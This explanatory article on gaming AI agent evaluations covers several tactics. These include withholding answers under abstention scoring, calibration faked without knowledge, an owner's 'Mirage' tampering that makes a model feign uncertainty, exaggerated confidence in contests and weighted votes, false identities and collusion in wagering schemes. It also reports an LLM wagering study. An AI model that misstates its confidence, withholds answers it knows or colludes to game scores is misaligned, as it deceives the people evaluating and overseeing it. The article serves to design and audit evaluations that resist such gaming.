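Such a report still doesn't show whether an agent is withholding answers or lacks them. Suppose A skipped a random half of its easy tasks, along with all the hard ones, at a penalty of 4. It would score 0.125 per task, the same as an honest agent for which only 25 of the 100 tasks were easy. A run with no penalty and an instruction to guess helps, because wrong answers then can't lower the agent's score. GPT-5-mini's abstention rate fell sharply under such an instruction, which showed that most of its abstentions came from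 caution. A model trained to refuse regardless of instructions could still withhold answers it knows.

The points also don't show why an agent declined. Ravikumar distinguishes abstaining because of low confidence from refusing because a policy forbids the answer, and wants safety benchmarks to score refusals separately. If a test gives both 0 points, a model that refuses a chemistry question for safety reasons gets the same score as one that declines because its confidence is low.

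Tests can also make blanket abstention costly, as UtilityBench and AgentAbstain do.

In the experiments that used a Brier or log reward alone, training ended with the agent always abstaining, so developers can cause this fault by accident.

### Calibration without knowledge

Agent C states 0.7 for every task. It is underconfident by 0.2 on the easy tasks and overconfident by 0.2 on the hard ones, and it is calibrated only because these errors cancel out.

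A forecaster can also use easy questions to hide poor calibration. Suppose it has stated 0.7 for 50 events and only 30 of them happened, a rate of 60%. It could then find 17 events that are certain to happen and state 0.7 for each of those too. It would then have 47 successes in 67 forecasts, or 70%. Its calibration would look excellent, even though the first 50 forecasts were too high on average and the other 17 were knowingly too low. The Brier score penalises this tactic, because each certain event adds 0.09 to the total penalty at a stated confidence of 0.7 and nothing at a confidence of 1.

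A forecaster can be almost perfectly calibrated while knowing nothing about the events it forecasts. Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved this in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998), even when an opponent who knows the forecaster's method and past forecasts chooses what happens next. If the forecaster followed a fixed rule, the opponent could easily defeat it by making it rain whenever the forecast chance of rain was below 0.5 and keeping it dry otherwise. But a forecaster that chooses partly at random can come as close as it likes to perfect calibration in the long run, with probability close to 1, on any sequence of events, as long as the opponent can't see the current random choice before deciding the outcome.

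A simple version of the method uses a fixed list of probabilities, such as 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1, and records how often events happened when each was forecast. Events can't have happened too rarely for a forecast of 0, or too often for a forecast of 1. The list must therefore contain either a probability with an accurate record, or two neighbours where events have happened too often for the lower one and too rarely for the higher one. The forecaster states the accurate probability if there is one, and otherwise picks one of the two neighbours at random. If the event happens, it worsens the lower neighbour's record but improves the higher one's, and if it doesn't happen, the reverse is true. The forecaster sets the odds of its random choice so that these effects nearly cancel on average, whatever the opponent does.

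Passing a calibration test, however long, therefore doesn't prove that a forecaster knows anything about the tasks. But a forecaster that used this method on the 100 example tasks, without looking at their difficulty, would drift towards stating 0.7 every time. Its Brier score and AUROC would then match C's, which are both worse than A's. Proper scores are harder to game this way because they reward discrimination as well as calibration. A tester still needs a reference forecast, as in a skill score, to see that C's Brier score of 0.21 reflects no knowledge of individual tasks.

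Checking calibration separately on easy and hard tasks also exposes C. A forecaster that knew the groups in advance could run Foster and Vohra's method within each one, but to pass it would have to end up stating about 0.9 on easy tasks and 0.5 on hard ones, which is the same information A provides. The check still misses differences within each group, so its usefulness depends on how the tasks are grouped.

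Foster and Vohra proved that the method is possible, but did not report an AI system using it. Milder cases occur in trained models. Tan and colleagues tested two rewards that meet the conditions of their theorem but penalise overconfidence less than underconfidence, one much more unevenly than the other. On the easy questions in DeepMath-103K, the Qwen 2.5 model trained with the more uneven reward had the better ECE, at 0.012 against 0.079. But its confidence barely separated right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.59 against 0.76, and its Brier score was worse, at 0.236 against 0.203. Both models were about 53% accurate, and a tester who chose between them by ECE would have picked the one with less informative confidence.

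### Confidence lowered by a model's owner

If an agent's vote counts in proportion to its stated confidence, the agent gains by exaggerating that confidence, as the next section explains. A model's owner may instead gain by making the model look unsure. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) describes a lender that wants to avoid certain applicants without openly rejecting them. The lender alters its model to be unsure about those people, and the model's abstention rule then sends them to a slow manual review. Regulators see few rejections and a delay that looks like caution.

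The lender can do this without making the model less accurate. In the method that Rabanser and colleagues call Mirage, the lender trains the model normally on everyone outside the chosen group. For people inside it, the training target gives a small share of the probability to the right answer and splits the rest evenly among all the possible answers, including the right one. With two possible answers and an extra share of 0.2, the target is 0.6 for the right answer and 0.4 for the wrong one. The model still picks the right answer but reports little confidence in it.

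| Task and chosen group | Group's share of the data | Accuracy within the group, before and after | ECE overall, before and after | Calibration gap at the targeted confidence | Audit time per record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan repayment: under-35s with low credit scores seeking home-improvement loans | 2.2% | 93.6%, 93.7% | 0.009, 0.029 | 0.11 | 0.42 seconds |
| Income: married people in professional jobs | 8.4% | 76.3%, 76.3% | 0.011, 0.023 | 0.09 | 0.73 seconds |
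| Age from photographs: white men | 22.9% | 61.7%, 61.8% | 0.067, 0.173 | 0.33 | 333 seconds |

Accuracy tests would miss the change, but calibration tests can find it because the model is right much more often than its confidence implies. Rabanser and colleagues propose an audit that sorts the model's answers to a set of reference cases into bins by confidence and checks that the gap between confidence and accuracy in every bin is below a tolerance. The owner must first commit to a particular model, then use zero-knowledge proofs, which cryptographically prove a statement without revealing the data behind it, to show that the confidences came from that model and that the auditor's calculation is correct. The auditor learns only whether the model passed.

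Proof that the owner ran the model correctly would not, on its own, rule out false uncertainty. Rabanser and colleagues show that an owner can build it into the model's weights for some inputs while leaving the output on all others unchanged, so a correct run would still give misleading confidence.

The audit works only if the reference cases include enough people from the chosen group. As Rabanser and colleagues removed more of them, the signs of tampering faded. Pooling the group with other people in the same confidence bin can also hide tampering. In the loan example, the group had about 94% accuracy and confidence near 0.6, so the gap should have been about 0.34. The measured gap in that bin was only 0.11, probably because the bin also included applicants with genuinely low confidence. An auditor who tolerated gaps of up to 0.1 would have missed the altered income model at the confidence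 it targeted.

A model can fail an audit without intending to game the score. An audit would flag Qwen 2.5 in some of the training runs by Tan and colleagues, where it settled on a stated confidence of about 10 out of 100 even while its written analysis expressed certainty, probably because it treated the scale as running from 0 to 10.

Time and communication also limit auditing. On the laptop setup used for the estimates, the face model needs 333 seconds and 1.27 gigabytes of communication per photograph, so auditing it on 1,000 images would take nearly four days.

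The audit would also miss an owner who lowered the model's accuracy. If accuracy in the chosen group fell to 60% along with confidence, the calibration gap would disappear, just as a model that states zero confidence and then gives up is correctly calibrated. An auditor therefore also has to compare accuracy across groups. Rabanser and colleagues demonstrated the manipulation on models they trained themselves and report no case of an institution using it.

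## How can an agent game returns, rankings and weighted votes?

An agent can look skilled without misstating any probabilities if it chooses bets that rarely lose. Suppose it pays 99.5 cents each for contracts that have a 99% chance of paying $1. Each contract is worth 99 cents, so the agent loses half a cent per contract on average. But it wins 99% of its bets, and it has about a 61% chance of winning the first 50 in a row. If it buys one contract per bet, those 50 wins would put it 25 cents ahead, while one loss among the 50 would leave it 75 cents behind.

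An agent can produce the same pattern at fair odds just by varying its stakes. Suppose it starts each day by betting $1 on a coin flip and doubles the stake after every loss until it wins. With $1,023 it can afford ten flips, so it makes $1 a day unless it loses all ten, in which case it loses the $1,023. Despite having no edge, it has a 95% chance of 50 profitable days in a row.

### Win rates and Sharpe ratios

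Win rate doesn't reflect the size of the rare loss. Investors often use the Sharpe ratio instead, which is the average return above what cash would earn, divided by the standard deviation of the returns. This ratio is also misleading when a record has no losses. If the agent stakes the same share of its bankroll on each 99.5-cent contract, 50 wins give 50 identical returns, so the standard deviation is zero and the ratio is infinite, even though the true ratio is about −0.05 per bet.

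The Sharpe ratio also counts large gains as risk. Returns of 1%, 1%, 1% and 13% have an average of 4% and a ratio of 0.77. If the agent threw away most of its best result and reported 5% instead of 13%, the average would fall to 2% but the ratio would rise to 1.15. *Sharpening Sharpe Ratios* (Goetzmann, Ingersoll and colleagues, 2002) works out how to maximize the ratio with options. Selling insurance against rare events, like buying 99.5-cent contracts, brings small, steady gains and an occasional very large loss.

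### A measure that resists manipulation

In *Portfolio Performance Manipulation and Manipulation-proof Performance Measures* (2007), Goetzmann, Ingersoll, Spiegel and Welch show that gaming can substantially distort popular measures even when trading is expensive. They propose a replacement. If *r*ₜ is the agent's return in period *t*, *c*ₜ is the return on cash, *T* is the number of periods and Δ is the length of each, the measure is

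Θ = ln( (1/*T*) × Σ [(1 + *r*ₜ)/(1 + *c*ₜ)]^(1 − *ρ*) ) / ((1 − *ρ*)Δ).

Θ is the steady growth rate that would give the same score as the agent's uneven returns. The number *ρ* sets how heavily the measure penalises risk. As *ρ* approaches 1, Θ approaches the bankroll's average log growth above that of cash.

A higher return in any period raises Θ, so an agent can't improve its score by throwing away gains. Each period adds its own term to the sum, so a lucky start gives the agent no reason to bet less afterwards to protect its score. The terms also penalise losses more than they reward equal gains, which makes fair bets unattractive.

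The table shows the measures for an agent that stakes half its bankroll on each 99.5-cent contract, assuming that cash earns nothing and each bet is one period.

| Measure, per bet | 50 wins | 49 wins and 1 loss | True long-run value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate | 100% | 98% | 99% |
| Sharpe ratio | Infinite | −0.11 | −0.05 |
| Θ with *ρ* = 1 (log growth) | 0.0025 | −0.0114 | −0.0044 |
| Θ with *ρ* = 3 | 0.0025 | −0.0268 | −0.0124 |

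Θ turns sharply negative once a loss occurs, but until then it is as misleading as the win rate. After 50 wins, the agent has the same Θ as one with a riskless return of 0.25% per bet. Raising *ρ* doesn't help, because it only changes the weight of returns that have already happened.

A tester who sees the individual bets can do better. The price shows that the agent risks 99.5 cents on each contract to gain half a cent, so it makes money only if fewer than one contract in 200 fails. Establishing that with 95% confidence would take 598 wins in a row.

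### Copying a skilled manager's record

Foster and Young call the general trick "performance-mimicking" in *The Hedge Fund Game* (2008). Suppose a skilled manager earns 10% a year for five years, which multiplies the investors' money by 1.61. An unskilled manager can make one fair bet each year that gains 10% with a probability of 1/1.1, or 91%, and otherwise loses everything. If the unskilled manager wins all five bets, which has a probability of 1/1.61, or 62%, the two sets of returns are identical, and no statistic calculated from them can tell the managers apart.

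If managers receive a fifth of any profit at the end, the unskilled manager can expect 62% of the skilled manager's fee, even though the unskilled manager's investors can expect no profit before fees. Foster and Young (2010), in *Gaming Performance Fees by Portfolio Managers*, prove that unskilled managers can still capture a sizable part of the fees when investors postpone payment, reclaim past bonuses or impose penalties. They conclude that no pay scheme based on returns alone can separate skilled from unskilled managers, and that reforms will fail unless investors can also see managers' positions and strategies.

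Foster and Young point out that this doesn't contradict the existence of a manipulation-proof measure. When *ρ* is 1 or more, Θ gives a bankrupt fund a score of minus infinity, but nobody can make its manager pay an infinite penalty. An AI developer can avoid that score too by publishing only the trading runs that didn't go bankrupt.

### When only first place pays

Under a proper scoring rule, an agent maximizes its expected score by reporting its true probabilities. In a contest with one prize, the agent wants to beat the others, and a different forecast can give it a better chance of winning. In *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007) model a forecaster who cares about both expected score and winning. They find that it should typically exaggerate its probabilities towards 0 or 1. They add that exaggeration can make well-calibrated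 forecasters look overconfident, so the overconfidence a tester sees in a contest may be strategic.

Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, give a simple example of how an agent can game a ranking. Two agents forecast one event, and the one with the better Brier score wins a prize. The first believes the event's probability is 0.8, and the second believes it is 0.9. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which it thinks has a 20% chance. If it reports 0.91 instead, it wins whenever the event happens, which it thinks has an 80% chance. The false report worsens its expected Brier score by only 0.012.

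With more rivals, an honest forecaster may have no chance of winning. *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an event with a true probability of 0.5. Alice forecasts 0.5, Bob 0.9 and Charlie 0.1. Alice is by far the best forecaster, but Bob beats her if the event happens and Charlie beats her if it doesn't.

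An agent can also improve its chance of ranking first by staking slightly more than its rival. Suppose two agents each make one bet at even odds with a 0.6 chance of winning, and the larger final bankroll takes the prize. One stakes 20% of its bankroll, the Kelly amount, and the other stakes 21%. The second agent finishes first whenever its own bet wins, whatever happens to its rival, so it has a 60% chance of the prize. The first agent could respond by staking 22%, and the two could keep raising their stakes until both bet everything.

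Contestants do plan their entries around the rankings. Andrew Landgraf won a 2017 contest to predict US college basketball results on Kaggle, a site for machine-learning competitions. In an interview quoted by Witkowski and colleagues, Landgraf described modelling the games and the other entrants' likely forecasts, then searching for the entry most likely to finish in the top five.

### Drawing lots for the prize

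Witkowski and colleagues prove that a contest can't make honesty strictly the best policy unless it picks the winner partly by chance. Their own rule builds on a payment scheme from Kilgour and Gerchak's *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules* (2004), which compares each forecaster's score with the average of the others. For one event and *n* agents, let *Sᵢ* be 1 minus agent *i*'s Brier score. Agent *i* wins the prize with probability

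1/*n* + (*Sᵢ* − average *S* of the other agents)/*n*.

These probabilities add up to 1. An agent's forecast affects its own chance only through *Sᵢ*, so it does best by reporting the probability it believes, which minimises its expected Brier score.

| First agent's forecast (it believes 0.8) | Chance of prize if the best score wins | Chance of prize in the lottery |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 20% | 50.5% |
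| 0.91 | 80% | 49.9% |

The lottery removes the reward for exaggeration, but it barely favours the better forecaster. With many events, the organiser can hold a separate lottery for each one and give the prize to the agent that wins the most. If the events are independent, agents still do best by reporting honestly, and the most accurate agent becomes more likely to win as the number of events grows. But its chances improve slowly because, as Witkowski and colleagues noted in a 2018 version of the paper, even a perfect forecaster facing the worst possible rivals has at most a 2/*n* chance of winning each lottery.

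The published bounds show how large the drawback can be. Suppose an organiser with 100 agents wants a 95% chance of choosing one whose average squared error, measured against the true probabilities, is within 0.1 of the best agent's.

| Rule | Number of events that is enough |
|---|---|
| Best total score wins, and everyone is honest | 1,500 |
| One lottery per event, original proof | 17.6 million |
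| One lottery per event, proof by Frongillo and colleagues | 444,000 |

Landgraf's contest had 442 entrants and the equivalent of 2,278 events. The lottery might need far fewer events in practice than these guarantees suggest, but Frongillo and colleagues also prove that the number needed in the worst case grows at least in proportion to *n* ln *n*. Their alternative doesn't guarantee exactly honest forecasts, but the number of events it needs grows only with ln *n*. It still draws the winner at random, but the odds change gradually with total score, so a small change in one forecast can't decide the contest. Any forecast further than a set distance from the agent's belief is then a bad choice whatever the others do.

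When events are related, an agent can again gain by lying. Suppose two agents forecast many events that will either all happen, with a probability of 0.8, or all fail to happen. If both say 0.8, each has an even chance of the prize. If one says 1 every time while the other still says 0.8, and the events happen, the first has a 52% chance of winning each lottery. Over enough events, it is then almost certain to win the most lotteries, so its chance of the prize is close to 80%. Holding one lottery for the whole contest would prevent this, but a much worse forecaster would then keep a large chance of winning however many events there were.

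### Votes weighted by confidence

A group of agents can combine its answers by giving more weight to the more confident members. Suppose two agents answer yes-or-no questions, one with a 0.9 chance of being right and the other with a 0.6 chance. If both report their confidence honestly and the group follows the more confident one, the group is right 90% of the time. If the weaker agent always claims 0.99 confidence, the group follows it instead and is right only 60% of the time. An agent that gains from influence has an incentive to make that claim, because the vote doesn't penalise it for being wrong.

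Wagering adds a penalty. *Self-Financed Wagering Mechanisms for Forecasting* (Lambert, Langford and colleagues, 2008) proposes weighted-score wagering.

1. Each agent *i* states a probability and puts up a wager *wᵢ*, the most it can lose.
2. When the outcome is known, the operator gives each agent a score *Sᵢ* between 0 and 1, such as 1 minus its Brier score.
3. The operator averages the scores, weighting each by its agent's wager.
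4. Each agent gains or loses *wᵢ* × (*Sᵢ* − weighted average score).

The gains and losses add up to zero, so the operator needs no money of its own. In this example, three agents bet on one event.

| Agent | Forecast | Wager | Payment if the event happens | Payment if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.9 | $10 | +$1.00 | −$3.00 |
| Y | 0.5 | $10 | −$1.40 | +$2.60 |
| Z | 0.7 | $20 | +$0.40 | +$0.40 |

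An agent's own score enters its payment twice, once directly and once through the average, contributing a total of *wᵢ*(1 − *wᵢ*/*W*)*Sᵢ*, where *W* is the sum of all wagers. The rest of the payment depends only on the other agents' scores. A risk-neutral agent, which cares only about its average profit, therefore wants to maximize its expected score. Under a proper scoring rule, it can do so by reporting its true belief. This argument assumes that seeing the others' forecasts wouldn't change the agent's belief.

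The wager reveals much less than the forecast. If the other agents have staked $30 in total and an agent expects to beat their average score by 0.01, its expected profit is 7.5 cents on a $10 wager and 23 cents on a $100 wager. Expected profit keeps rising with the wager, so the agent should stake all it can, as should one that expects to win by 0.2. An agent that expects to score below the others' average should stake nothing. A large wager therefore shows that an agent has money and expects some advantage, but not how big an advantage it expects.

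An agent that ignores what others might know will always stake something, because it expects no forecast to score better than its own. Overconfident agents with large budgets would then dominate the group.

### Language models that learn what to wager

In July 2026, Luo, Pennock and Wang (2026), in *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms*, changed the payment to make the wager more informative. Their version, WALLA, pays agent *i*

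*wᵢ* × (*Sᵢ* − *Bᵢ* − *λwᵢ*),

where *Bᵢ* is a benchmark calculated only from the other agents' forecasts and wagers, and *λ* is a charge that makes large wagers increasingly expensive. The best wager is now the agent's expected lead over the benchmark divided by 2*λ*, or nothing if it expects to fall behind. An agent with twice the expected lead should stake twice as much.

The experiment used four small language models, two of them specialised in medicine. The models stayed fixed, but each had a small added network that learned from past payments how much to wager, based on the model's internal activity. The group's forecast was the average of the models' forecasts, weighted by their wagers. The table compares its accuracy with that of a plain average, an average weighted by how concentrated each model's probabilities were, and a central system with access to every model's internal activity.

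| Test | Plain average | Weighted by confidence | Weighted by wagers | Central system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubMedQA, four copies of one model, one given the relevant abstract | 71.7% | 79.2% | 87.0% | 87.8% |
| PubMedQA, four different models, one given the relevant abstract | 76.5% | 77.3% | 82.1% | 84.8% |
| The same, with another model given an irrelevant abstract | 74.6% | 71.4% | 81.2% | 84.4% |
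| MedMCQA, four different models | 76.5% | 74.4% | 81.2% | 82.7% |
| MMLU, four different models | 85.2% | 86.6% | 86.8% | 87.1% |

Weighting votes by wagers beat weighting them by confidence in every row, and in two rows weighting by confidence was worse than not weighting at all. On MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions, the wagering group also beat its best member, which scored 79.8%. The group did not beat its best member on MMLU, because that model scored 87.2% alone.

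Weighting by confidence failed most clearly on an artificial forecasting task in which the evidence often made the right forecast less certain. Only one of the four copies saw the evidence. Weighting by confidence gave that copy the lowest weight every time, while wagering always gave it the highest. Wagering became less accurate as the group grew, and its forecasts were much further from the correct probabilities with twelve copies than with four.

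The wagering group's forecasts were often poorly calibrated, with an ECE of 0.098 in the first test compared with 0.023 for the plain average. But the payments do reward each model for improving its own calibration. Recalibrating one model, Gemma 2, halved its average loss on MedMCQA, partly because it wagered less on questions where other models were stronger.

The experiment shows that models can learn when they have an advantage. Their forecasts were fixed, so it didn't test whether they would forecast honestly. The operator may also have to subsidise the payments. With the study's settings, the subsidy could reach 0.5 points per question, however many agents took part.

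### False identities

If a vote counts each account separately, an agent has an incentive to open more accounts. Paying every account its own score creates the same incentive, as Cummings, Pennock and Vaughan (2016) point out in *The Possibilities and Limitations of Private Prediction Markets*. The prize lottery has the same weakness. If two agents make identical forecasts and one enters under ten names, that agent has a 10 in 11 chance of winning.

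Weighted-score wagering avoids this. If Z split its $20 between two accounts that both said 0.7, each would earn 20 cents and nobody else's payment would change. According to Cummings and colleagues, Lambert and colleagues proved that no other fixed payment rule combines this property with honest forecasting, equal treatment of agents, payments that add up to zero, and a guarantee that one agent's improvement never helps another.

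WALLA loses the protection because its charge grows with the square of the wager, so splitting a large wager into several small ones lowers the total charge. Suppose *λ* is 0.5, the other agents have staked 2 in total and an agent expects to beat their average score by 0.2. With one account, it should stake 0.2 and can expect to earn 0.020. With two accounts staking 0.2 each, it can expect to earn 0.033 in total and has twice the influence on the group's forecast.

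### Collusion and free profits

In the three-agent example, Z makes 40 cents whatever happens. It doesn't need to know anything about the event, only that the others disagree and roughly where the middle of their forecasts lies. Chen, Devanur and colleagues show in *Removing Arbitrage from Wagering Mechanisms* that weighted-score wagering has a range of forecasts that guarantee an agent a profit whenever the other agents disagree. They also design alternatives in which the operator can keep that money. One of the two versions of WALLA also rules out riskless profits, but in that version an agent can sometimes gain when a rival's forecast improves.

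X and Y can take away Z's profit by colluding. If they report their true beliefs, they lose 40 cents between them in either outcome. If they agree beforehand to both say 0.7, all three forecasts match and nobody pays anything. The operator then never learns that one of them believed 0.9 and the other 0.5.

Lambert and colleagues wrote that a group maximises its total expected payment only when every member is honest. This holds if the members share a belief. But Chen and colleagues cite a 2011 result by Chun and Shachter that agents with different beliefs can do better as a coalition by making the same forecast, as X and Y do here. Copies of one language model would often share a belief, but models from different developers, or copies with different information, might not.

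### Risk aversion

The argument for honesty also fails if an agent dislikes risk. Suppose an agent believes an event has a probability of 0.9 and wagers its whole $10 bankroll against a much larger pool of agents who all say 0.5. An honest forecast maximizes its average profit, gaining $2.40 if the event happens and losing $5.60 if it doesn't. But an agent that wants its bankroll to grow as fast as possible, which is the logic of the Kelly stake, gives the loss more weight and does best to say about 0.81. Lambert and colleagues defend the assumption of risk neutrality for small amounts of money, and the distortion does shrink when the wager is a smaller share of the bankroll. If the same agent had $100 and wagered only $10 of it, its best forecast would be about 0.89.
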